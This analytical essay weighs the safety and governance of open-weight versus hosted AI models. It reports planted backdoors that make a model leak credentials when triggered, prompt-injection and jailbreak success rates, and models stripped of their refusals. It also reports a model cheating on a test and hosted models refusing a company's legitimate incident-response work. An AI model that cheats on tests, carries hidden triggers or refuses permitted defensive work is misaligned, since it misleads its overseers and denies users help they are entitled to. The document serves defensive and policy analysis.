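A bank or hospital that runs its own model usually wants safeguards but has to supply them itself. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published for such organisations. The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

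The two companies recommend controls that the organisation can update quickly, because retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears. Their examples are input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. The organisation should also watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, new methods of misuse and changes to the repositories that distribute the model. A hosted provider would do much of this work for all its customers.

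Before any of that, the organisation has to confirm that it has the right file. An open-weight model may pass through several parties between the developer and the user, and any of them could alter it. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior".

The reason for this order is that someone can hide a *backdoor* in a model, so that it behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, it handed over a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. Another team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

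Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no ordinary test contains, in which case running more of those tests doesn't help.

A *cryptographic signature* lets an organisation check that its copy of a model matches the file the developer published. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the published file and signs it with a secret key. The organisation calculates the fingerprint of its own copy and checks it against the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has changed even one parameter, the fingerprints will differ. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording its integrity as an unresolved risk.

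Checking the file early also helps because some model files can do damage before the model answers any questions. Developers have often distributed weights in the Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. F5 Labs warns that a repository's automatic scanning doesn't guarantee that such a file is safe.

A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the developer published. F5 Labs notes that developers rarely disclose their training data, so a buyer cannot rule out a problem that was already in the model when it was published. The developer's name may also be a poor guide to a model's origins. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from Cisco, points out that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. NVIDIA's signature on such a model would confirm that NVIDIA released it, but an organisation that wanted to avoid Qwen would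 also need to read the documentation.

Once an organisation knows which file it has, it can test how the model behaves. The safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker for this purpose in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's results for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

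Those two models are at opposite ends of the range, so the difference between them exaggerates the usual gap between open and closed models. A closed model's score may also include protections that run on the provider's servers. Closed models do not always behave better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time on a test of whether models cheat to get a good score. Still, an organisation that gives Nemotron access to email or web pages would need its own protection against hidden instructions.

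Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a new tool for such testing, Model Risk Bench, a free suite that NVIDIA released on 1 December. It combines tests with further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. Artificial Analysis also uses NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks in a new safety index, which includes both harmful and legitimate requests to check that stronger safeguards don't make a model useless.

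In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA argues that safety depends on the whole system around the weights, including identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation. NVIDIA sells the chips that organisations need to run open models, so it has an interest in presenting the risks as manageable. But its list closely matches the layers that a hosted provider supplies, and if an organisation running its own model skips one, no provider will supply it.

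### How well do local safeguards work?

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built one of the few measured examples, a system for small local models that combines existing kinds of filter. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about four billion parameters.

SafeShield first checks the request with pattern rules and a small classifier, and stops if it finds a problem. It then classifies the user's intent, and a message suggesting self-harm, for example, triggers special instructions to the model. For factual questions, it looks up relevant passages in the organisation's documents. After the model answers, SafeShield checks the answer for harmful content and signs that the model made something up. It records every decision so that staff can trace where a failure occurred.

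| Test | Model alone | With SafeShield |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked (of 200) | 69.0% | 88.0% |
| Harmless prompts allowed (of 200) | 98.5% | 89.5% |
| Successful attacks on HarmBench (400 harmful prompts) | 15.75% | 0.25% |
| Average time per HarmBench prompt | 2.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

In the first two tests, SafeShield blocked 38 more harmful prompts than the model alone and 18 more harmless ones. Half the test prompts were harmful, which makes this trade-off look better than it would in most organisations. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, SafeShield would stop about two more harmful requests in every 10,000 and block about 900 more harmless ones. A company would probably have to relax the rules before its staff would tolerate the system.

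The speedup also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. SafeShield was fast on HarmBench because it rejected most prompts before the model wrote anything. A harmless request must pass through the remaining stages, and one of the output checks makes the model write several more versions of its answer to see whether they agree. When Zhou and colleagues switched off only the input check, the average time rose to four seconds.

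Most of the protection on HarmBench came from the input check. Without it, 6.75% of attacks succeeded, whereas removing only the output check made no difference. In a separate experiment, the share of harmful prompts that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0% when the input check could log its decisions but not block requests. An organisation that only logs a filter's warnings therefore gets much less protection than one that lets the filter block requests.

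SafeShield did less well on a broader set of 600 cases that Zhou and colleagues assembled. It correctly handled 83% of all cases, 81% of the harmful or adversarial requests, and 70% of the cases where the problem was in the model's answer. So the near-perfect HarmBench result poorly predicts how the system would perform on less familiar requests.

Zhou and colleagues used one main model. Their system, SafeShield, treats every request separately, so it can't detect a harmful project split into innocent-looking questions, although an organisation could search its decision records for such patterns later. SafeShield also depends on an operator who wants the safeguards, because whoever controls the server can switch it off as easily as any other program.

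### How capable are open models?

The loss of controls matters more if the models people can download are nearly as capable as the closed ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, takes an open model released on date *D* and finds the earliest date *T* on which any closed model had reached at least the same score. The lag is then

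*D* − *T*.

On this measure, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching the closed GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show this nine-point difference, which would have mattered to someone choosing a model that month.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

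For cybersecurity alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later cybersecurity estimate, from October.

| Source and date | What it measured | Leading open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
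| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't necessarily mean open models have fallen further behind since July, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. But both sets of results suggest that open models lag somewhat more in cybersecurity than they do overall.

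An open model such as Kimi K3 can be well behind the frontier on exploits but close to it on ordinary programming. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, though The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2. Moonshot claims that K3 outperforms both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

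All these estimates could be too low or too high. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. But researchers who want to keep their questions private often test open models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes the gap look larger than it is.

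Interconnects objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test coding tasks in simple, standardised set-ups with a command line, a loop and a fixed budget of tokens. Neither open nor closed models normally work that way in products such as Claude Code. The lag between open and closed models could be longer or shorter if they were compared as complete systems, including their harnesses.

The lag before open models match a dangerous skill is roughly how long a provider's restrictions can keep that skill from people who fail the account checks. Anthropic can limit the cybersecurity help Fable users get, but once an open model has the restricted skill, those users can turn to it instead. Approved defenders get a head start equal to the lag. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less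 time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

### What fits on the user's hardware

Few people can run the strongest open models at home. To generate text at a useful speed, a computer needs to keep the weights in fast memory. The space they take up is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the Qwen 3.8 model that Alibaba previewed in July has 2.4 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. The table applies the formula to these two models and two smaller ones. Developers often work with 16 bits per parameter, and users reduce this to 8 or 4 by quantizing the model.

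| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A graphics card with 32 GB of memory, which is a lot for a home computer, can easily hold Qwen3-4B but can't hold gpt-oss-120B, even at 4 bits. A server with eight 192 GB chips has 1,536 GB in total and could hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits, with 136 GB left for everything else, including the model's context. The context takes more memory as tasks get longer and more people use the server. At 8 bits, Kimi K3 would need two such servers.

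Quantization can also change how a model behaves. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which compression introduced or worsened safety problems, so an organisation should test the compressed version it intends to use.

Speed is a separate limit. To produce each token for a single user, a computer normally has to read all the weights involved from memory, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read for each token.

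A 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter occupies 15 GB. It can generate at most about 67 tokens per second on a graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second, or about 7 from ordinary computer memory read at 100 GB per second. An agent that needs a million tokens for a long job would take at least four hours on the card and almost 42 hours using ordinary memory.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This makes them faster, but the computer still needs room for all the weights because different tokens use different parts. Unlike a single user, a host can also serve many customers each time it reads the weights, which spreads the cost of the hardware.

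Because of these limits, individuals can't run models as large as organisations can. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can run a model without refusals. Such a laptop could hold a model the size of Qwen3-4B, but nothing close to the size of Kimi K3. The published estimates of the lag are for the best open models, so the lag must be longer for someone using a home computer, though none of the estimates measures it.

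An individual can rent a server, as ProjectDiscovery did for its backdoor experiment. This gets around the memory limit but brings back a weak form of account check, because the rental company knows who is paying, though it may never see the prompts.

Users who run a model locally also have to supply the features that a provider would have managed, such as a harness that handles long histories well. An organisation with good engineers may manage this, but someone who just downloads a model and types questions into it will probably get much weaker performance than its benchmark scores suggest.

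### Protections that travel with the weights

Since a user can discard everything around the weights, developers have looked for protections inside them. One is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data. The model then never learns it, so removing the model's refusals reveals little. NPR reports early research in which filtering out material related to biological weapons made a model give potentially harmful answers less often. Researchers have also found that filtered models are harder to retrain for harmful purposes with a few examples.

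Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity because much of the most dangerous biology consists of specialised facts and laboratory methods, which appear in a relatively small and recognisable set of documents. A model that has never read those documents can't easily work out what they contain, and it can't check a guess without a laboratory.

Hacking relies far more on general programming skill. To find a flaw, a model has to understand what code does and notice where it could go wrong, and it needs the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer could remove texts about known attacks, but a strong programming model might rediscover the techniques by running code and learning from the errors. Removing enough data to prevent that would probably ruin the model for its main commercial use.

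Even in biology, filtering can remove material that would help a vaccine researcher as well as someone making a weapon, and a developer can't restore it for approved users by loosening a classifier. Users can also supply the missing information by pasting it into the prompt or giving the model a search tool. Filtering therefore works best against people who don't already know what to look for.

Developers can also try to make the weights resist tampering, so that further training does not restore harmful behaviour, or use "unlearning" methods to erase selected knowledge after training. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called these ideas promising but acknowledged that critics had found them either harmful to useful skills or too easy to get around. The evidence is still thin enough that AISI describes the ratings in its guide to open-weight safeguards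 as its researchers' best guesses.

Tamper resistance in published weights has to meet a harder standard than a hosted classifier, because one person who defeats it can share the modified copy. If 100 groups each have an independent 2% chance of defeating it, the chance that it survives all of them is only 0.98^100, or about 13%. People who attack a hosted classifier each have to succeed separately, and the provider can fix the weakness afterwards.

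Because users can modify a model once they have its weights, developers have good reason to test it in a tampered state before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025. The company delayed the release, trained a version of the model to perform malicious tasks and tested what it could do. It concluded that the model posed no substantially greater danger than others already available, and published the weights. Hundreds of versions without refusals soon appeared.

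Such a test measures raw capability more closely than a test of the original model with its refusals intact. But its result depends on how well the company imitates a determined attacker and on which other models are available for comparison at the time. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, and Özcan and colleagues found no comparable evaluations from either company.

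Signatures also come with the weights, but they help only users who want an unaltered model. Someone who wants a version without refusals can ignore the missing signature.

A developer that hasn't published its weights can also let customers run an encrypted copy. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. A key service releases the decryption key only if the customer's server proves which hardware and software it is running and meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later.

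This would restore some of the control that developers lose when they publish weights. A bank could keep its prompts on its premises while the developer prevented it from copying or altering the model. The bank would own the hardware but would not fully control the wrapper, so the arrangement falls between hosted and local use. The standard governs where a model can run, not what people ask it, so the developer would still need the bank to run classifiers and keep logs, or would have to require approved safeguards before releasing the key.

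The standard is still a preview for developers. OPAQUE reports that it completed the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. But the 91 public tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip, so passing them confirms only that the program's logic works. Researchers have extracted keys from this kind of hardware by physical attacks, and a signature made with a stolen key looks genuine. A customer with the server in its own building has more opportunity to try such an attack than someone using a hosted model over the internet.

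## Are hosted models easier to govern than locally run ones?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its controls, and whoever runs the model can take them over. Whether hosted models are easier to govern therefore depends on who is governing them. The developer wants to prevent misuse, and a state wants to protect the public and its own security. An organisation that uses a model wants reliable, lawful results for its staff, while outside researchers want to check the model's safety without having to trust the developer.

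| Function | Hosted model | Locally run model | Who finds it easier with hosting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The provider can monitor all traffic; customers see their own | The operator can record everything; the developer sees nothing | Developer, and a state that can demand its records |
| Restricting use | The provider sets classifiers and access tiers for everyone | The operator sets its own limits | Developer and state |
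| Withdrawing access | The provider can stop serving the model | Nobody can recall every copy | Developer and state |
| Repairing faults | One repair reaches every customer, and so does one mistake | Each operator has to install the repair but can test it first | Developer, and organisations with few engineers |
| Tracing a culprit | Accounts and logs lead to a key, though not always to a person | Investigators have the operator's records, if any, and traces left with the victim | Developer and state |
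| Outside inspection | Researchers need permission to study more than the answers | Anyone can study published weights, but not how other people use them | Nobody, where the weights are public |

Locally run models have very different kinds of operators. A regulator can inspect a bank that runs its own model, demand its logs and order it to delete the file. Someone who runs a model at home to misuse it will not keep logs that the police could use. States therefore have more difficulty governing individuals and small groups with suitable hardware.

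Tracing an attack can depend heavily on a provider's records, as the July attack shows. Willison recounts that Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one until OpenAI came forward. If an unknown person had run the agents on private hardware, investigators would have had only the traces left on other companies' servers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

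In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from every customer within hours of a government order. The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the models' release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

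The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

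Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns. One outsider, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, supports Anthropic's account after reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic gave her. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes her as saying that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research.

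On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Mythos users, including partners abroad.

Before Fable's return, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It covered every Fable user, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison is right, users accepted those extra blocks to stop Fable from giving help that weaker models would still give.

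If Anthropic had released Fable's weights for download on 9 June, the order could have stopped new downloads from American websites, but copies downloaded in the first three days would have kept working without the new classifier. This is strong evidence that hosting makes withdrawal easier. But the withdrawal was also crude. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, and Americans lost access too, because a provider can sort users only by what it knows about them.

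### Who controls the provider?

The power to stop a model helps only if someone uses it well. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the ExploitGym test continue in June despite the warning signs. A provider also loses money and customers when it restricts a popular model. In the Fable case, Anthropic thought the reported problem was too small to justify withdrawing the model, but acted because the government ordered it to.

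The order worked because Anthropic is an American company. The US government could not have switched off a model running on a Chinese company's servers in the same way. Other governments had no part in the decision, although it affected their citizens. A hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable would have lost it on a Friday night without any French official having considered the matter. A state that doesn't host the leading models can therefore depend on another state for access to them.

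The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required Anthropic to hold a licence before exporting the models to any foreign person. But the weights never left Anthropic's control, and users received only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether sending an answer to a foreigner exports anything. In the government's favour, the export lawyer Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

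Critics mostly objected to the process. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies but asks for a more transparent procedure based on better evidence. Anthropic also wants the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases through a fair, clear and open process.

In the same period, the government influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without such an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The law firm Steptoe says there were about 20 partner organisations, all approved by the White House. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. Hosting made the arrangement practical because a provider can admit customers one at a time. However,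 an organisation left off a secret list has no obvious way to appeal.

The suspension also led Anthropic to promise designated government officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for their tests. These promises are voluntary, so they depend on Anthropic continuing to see an advantage in keeping them.

### What an organisation gains by running the model

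A hosted model can change suddenly. Customers had no say when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. An organisation that runs its own model chooses when to change it, can test the new version first, and can keep the old one for as long as it likes. If a patient or a court questions a decision a year later, the organisation can rerun the case on the same weights and harness, whereas a hosted provider may have retired the model by then.

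An organisation that runs a model locally can also keep complete logs without sending them to another company, and a foreign export order can't switch off the copy it already has. But that copy keeps its faults until someone updates it. Customers of a hosted model get repairs automatically, while a small firm with its own server may never install them.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 US congressional report on three companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb valued the "full flexibility" of open models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the model's files against cryptographic fingerprints and uses several overlapping guardrails. The companies supplied this information themselves,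 and all three employ many engineers, so their practices are better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual.

Outside researchers gain the most from published weights. They can measure a model's internal activity, remove parts of the model or retrain it to see how its behaviour changes, and publish the results without asking the developer. To do the same with a hosted model, they need an agreement like the ones OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR and others, and the provider decides how much they see.

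Access to the weights still doesn't make a model easy to understand, because the file contains billions of numbers and no explanation of them. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a Qwen model and warned that almost nothing a typical company runs would detect it. Studying the weights also doesn't reveal how people use the model, so a provider with good logs could discover a new kind of misuse that researchers with the same weights would never see.

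### When safeguards shut out the defenders

Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after the July break-in because the safeguards on hosted models blocked its investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the investigation involved submitting many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code. A later report from the company, described by Fortune (2026), identified the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

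GLM-5.2 helped the staff build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, also stayed on Hugging Face's systems, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had handled the requests.

The classifiers could not reliably tell an investigator from an attacker, because both send the same code. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites Diana Kelley, Noma Security's security chief, as objecting that no frontier provider offered investigators a verified way around the safeguards. Anthropic's Defense Access has covered incident response since October, but its target for deciding on applications is two days, so it mainly helps organisations that apply before an attack.

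Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The case supports that modest conclusion. One skilled team with suitable hardware needed an open model in an emergency, but that doesn't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too.

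### The dispute over open weights

A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, the case became part of a larger political argument. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the White House accused the company of building it by distilling Fable, according to The Next Web. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

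On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a letter defending open weights. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models; Anthropic did not sign.

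Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for open weights on economic and security grounds. It says they let organisations build on advanced models cheaply without depending on one supplier. They also give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers and let many people look for weaknesses. If a few closed models dominate, each becomes a single point of failure whose problems outsiders may not detect. The signatories admit that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of a ban.

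Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop the people he worries about, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US companies. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

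Amodei disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. Hugging Face's experience does not refute this, because a company can close a software flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. Broad access could therefore favour defenders against software attacks but not against biological weapons.

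They also disagree about when to act. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw it once the harm appears. After an open release, the same evidence may come too late. This is a strong argument for testing the most capable open models before publication, although a mistaken test result could keep a useful model from the public. Tech Policy Press published a similar middle position, that open models should not be banned but there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

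Critics suspect that commercial interest shapes Anthropic's view. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, who believes American companies' safety concerns are real but finds it suspicious that they are calling for a slower pace just as Chinese models undercut them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the leading companies form a "safety cartel". Anthropic also has a particular grievance, because Kimi K3 competes with the model that Moonshot allegedly copied.

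Supporters of open models also have financial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks AI, which all signed the letter, can sell access to models that somebody else paid to train. OpenAI signed too, yet its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Since nearly everyone in the dispute stands to gain or lose money, it is more useful to ask whom a proposal would bind than to compare motives. Compulsory testing would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but open developers would probably find it harder to pass because they can't rely on a classifier that users can remove.

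The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping gave a speech at a conference in Shanghai that urged attendees to "encourage open-source" but also warned about AI's advance. The Wire China suggests that Beijing may now need to limit an open-source policy that has served it well. In Europe, Özcan and colleagues describe governments "from Brussels to Beijing" as promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed. They want policy to move beyond a choice between open and closed, with better technical safeguards and standards for the most capable open models.

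### What the law can reach

The European Union's AI Act treats hosted and locally run models similarly once they are powerful enough. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents. The Act exempts developers of models with free and open licences from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

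A hosted provider can comply with a recall by ending its service in Europe, but a recall of an open model would reach only the developer's download page and commercial hosts. A developer with no staff or property in Europe may also ignore a fine.

By early December 2026, the United States had many proposals but no comparable federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bills in the table. The last row lists a rule already in force.

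| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on a model that someone already runs at home |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A frontier developer, if the Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues an emergency order | None, though an order could prevent a release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies it covers, which must be able to shut down their AI systems | Probably none |
| SAFE AI Act | Makers of software for bypassing AI safety controls; the bill also sets up a process for testing models | Could restrict tools for removing refusals |
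| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Developers and operators of agents involved in hacking, through lawsuits | Could make the operator pay, if the victim can find them |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | None |

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would cover a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release, so it could apply to tests like the one that led to the July attack. The kill-switch bill would be harder to apply to open models, because a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The law would either exclude those copies or count them as the developer's systems, which would in effect make it illegal to publish the weights of a covered model.

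Congress also has to decide how far federal law should override state laws such as California's SB 53. A Senate draft would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead set a national minimum and override only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They also expect that states may move faster than Congress.

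Other proposals would encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance asked Congress in December to preserve access to open models.

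Cloud companies are more practical to regulate than individual users, because there are fewer of them and the largest open models need expensive servers. A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries including China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A data centre operator can also need a licence before using chips it already has to serve such a customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let the department require licences for remote access to such equipment when the use poses a serious risk.

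These rules can slow a Chinese developer that wants to train a larger model abroad, but they do little about an American who asks a finished model for help with a crime. To address that, a law would have to make hosts check their customers or run classifiers on open models. Lawfare mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which would push hosts to drop them. Duties like these would affect someone who rents a server for Kimi K3, but not someone who runs a small model on a laptop.

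### How much does a local substitute weaken control?

If people can download a model that is nearly as capable as a restricted hosted one, the restriction protects the public less. For one kind of harmful task, let *h* be a misuser's chance of success with the unrestricted hosted model, *r* the chance with its safeguards on, and *l* the chance with a local model. Let *s* be the share of misusers who are able and willing to switch to the local model when it is the better choice. The safeguards then reduce the average chance of success by

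*h* − [(1 − *s*) × *r* + *s* × max(*r*, *l*)].

In this invented example, *h* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.10.

| Local alternative | *l* | *s* | Reduction in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Much weaker model; half switch | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Nearly equal model; half switch | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Nearly equal model; nine in ten switch | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

Even in the last row, the safeguards do some good. But they also inconvenience honest users, and that inconvenience stays the same as the benefit shrinks.

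The value of *l* varies greatly by task. For the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, it was apparently close to *h*, since Kimi K2.7 found the same ones, so blocking that help achieved little. For long attacks on well-defended networks, the gap between *l* and *h* is probably much larger, because open models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a low score for "capability gain" if weaker or widely available tools could do the same job.

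The value of *s* depends on money, skill and knowledge. The strongest open models need a server, a good harness and someone who can set them up. A hacking group may have all three, while an angry teenager with a laptop probably doesn't. A misuser may also prefer a weaker local model because no provider keeps a log of the work. In that case the police receive no warning and the provider has no account to ban, a further loss that the formula leaves out.

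Honest users can switch too, and many have good reasons. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American token requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and the figure leaves out models that companies run privately. But these requests still go to a hosted service, so much open-weight use is not local, and a law that put duties on hosts could cover it.

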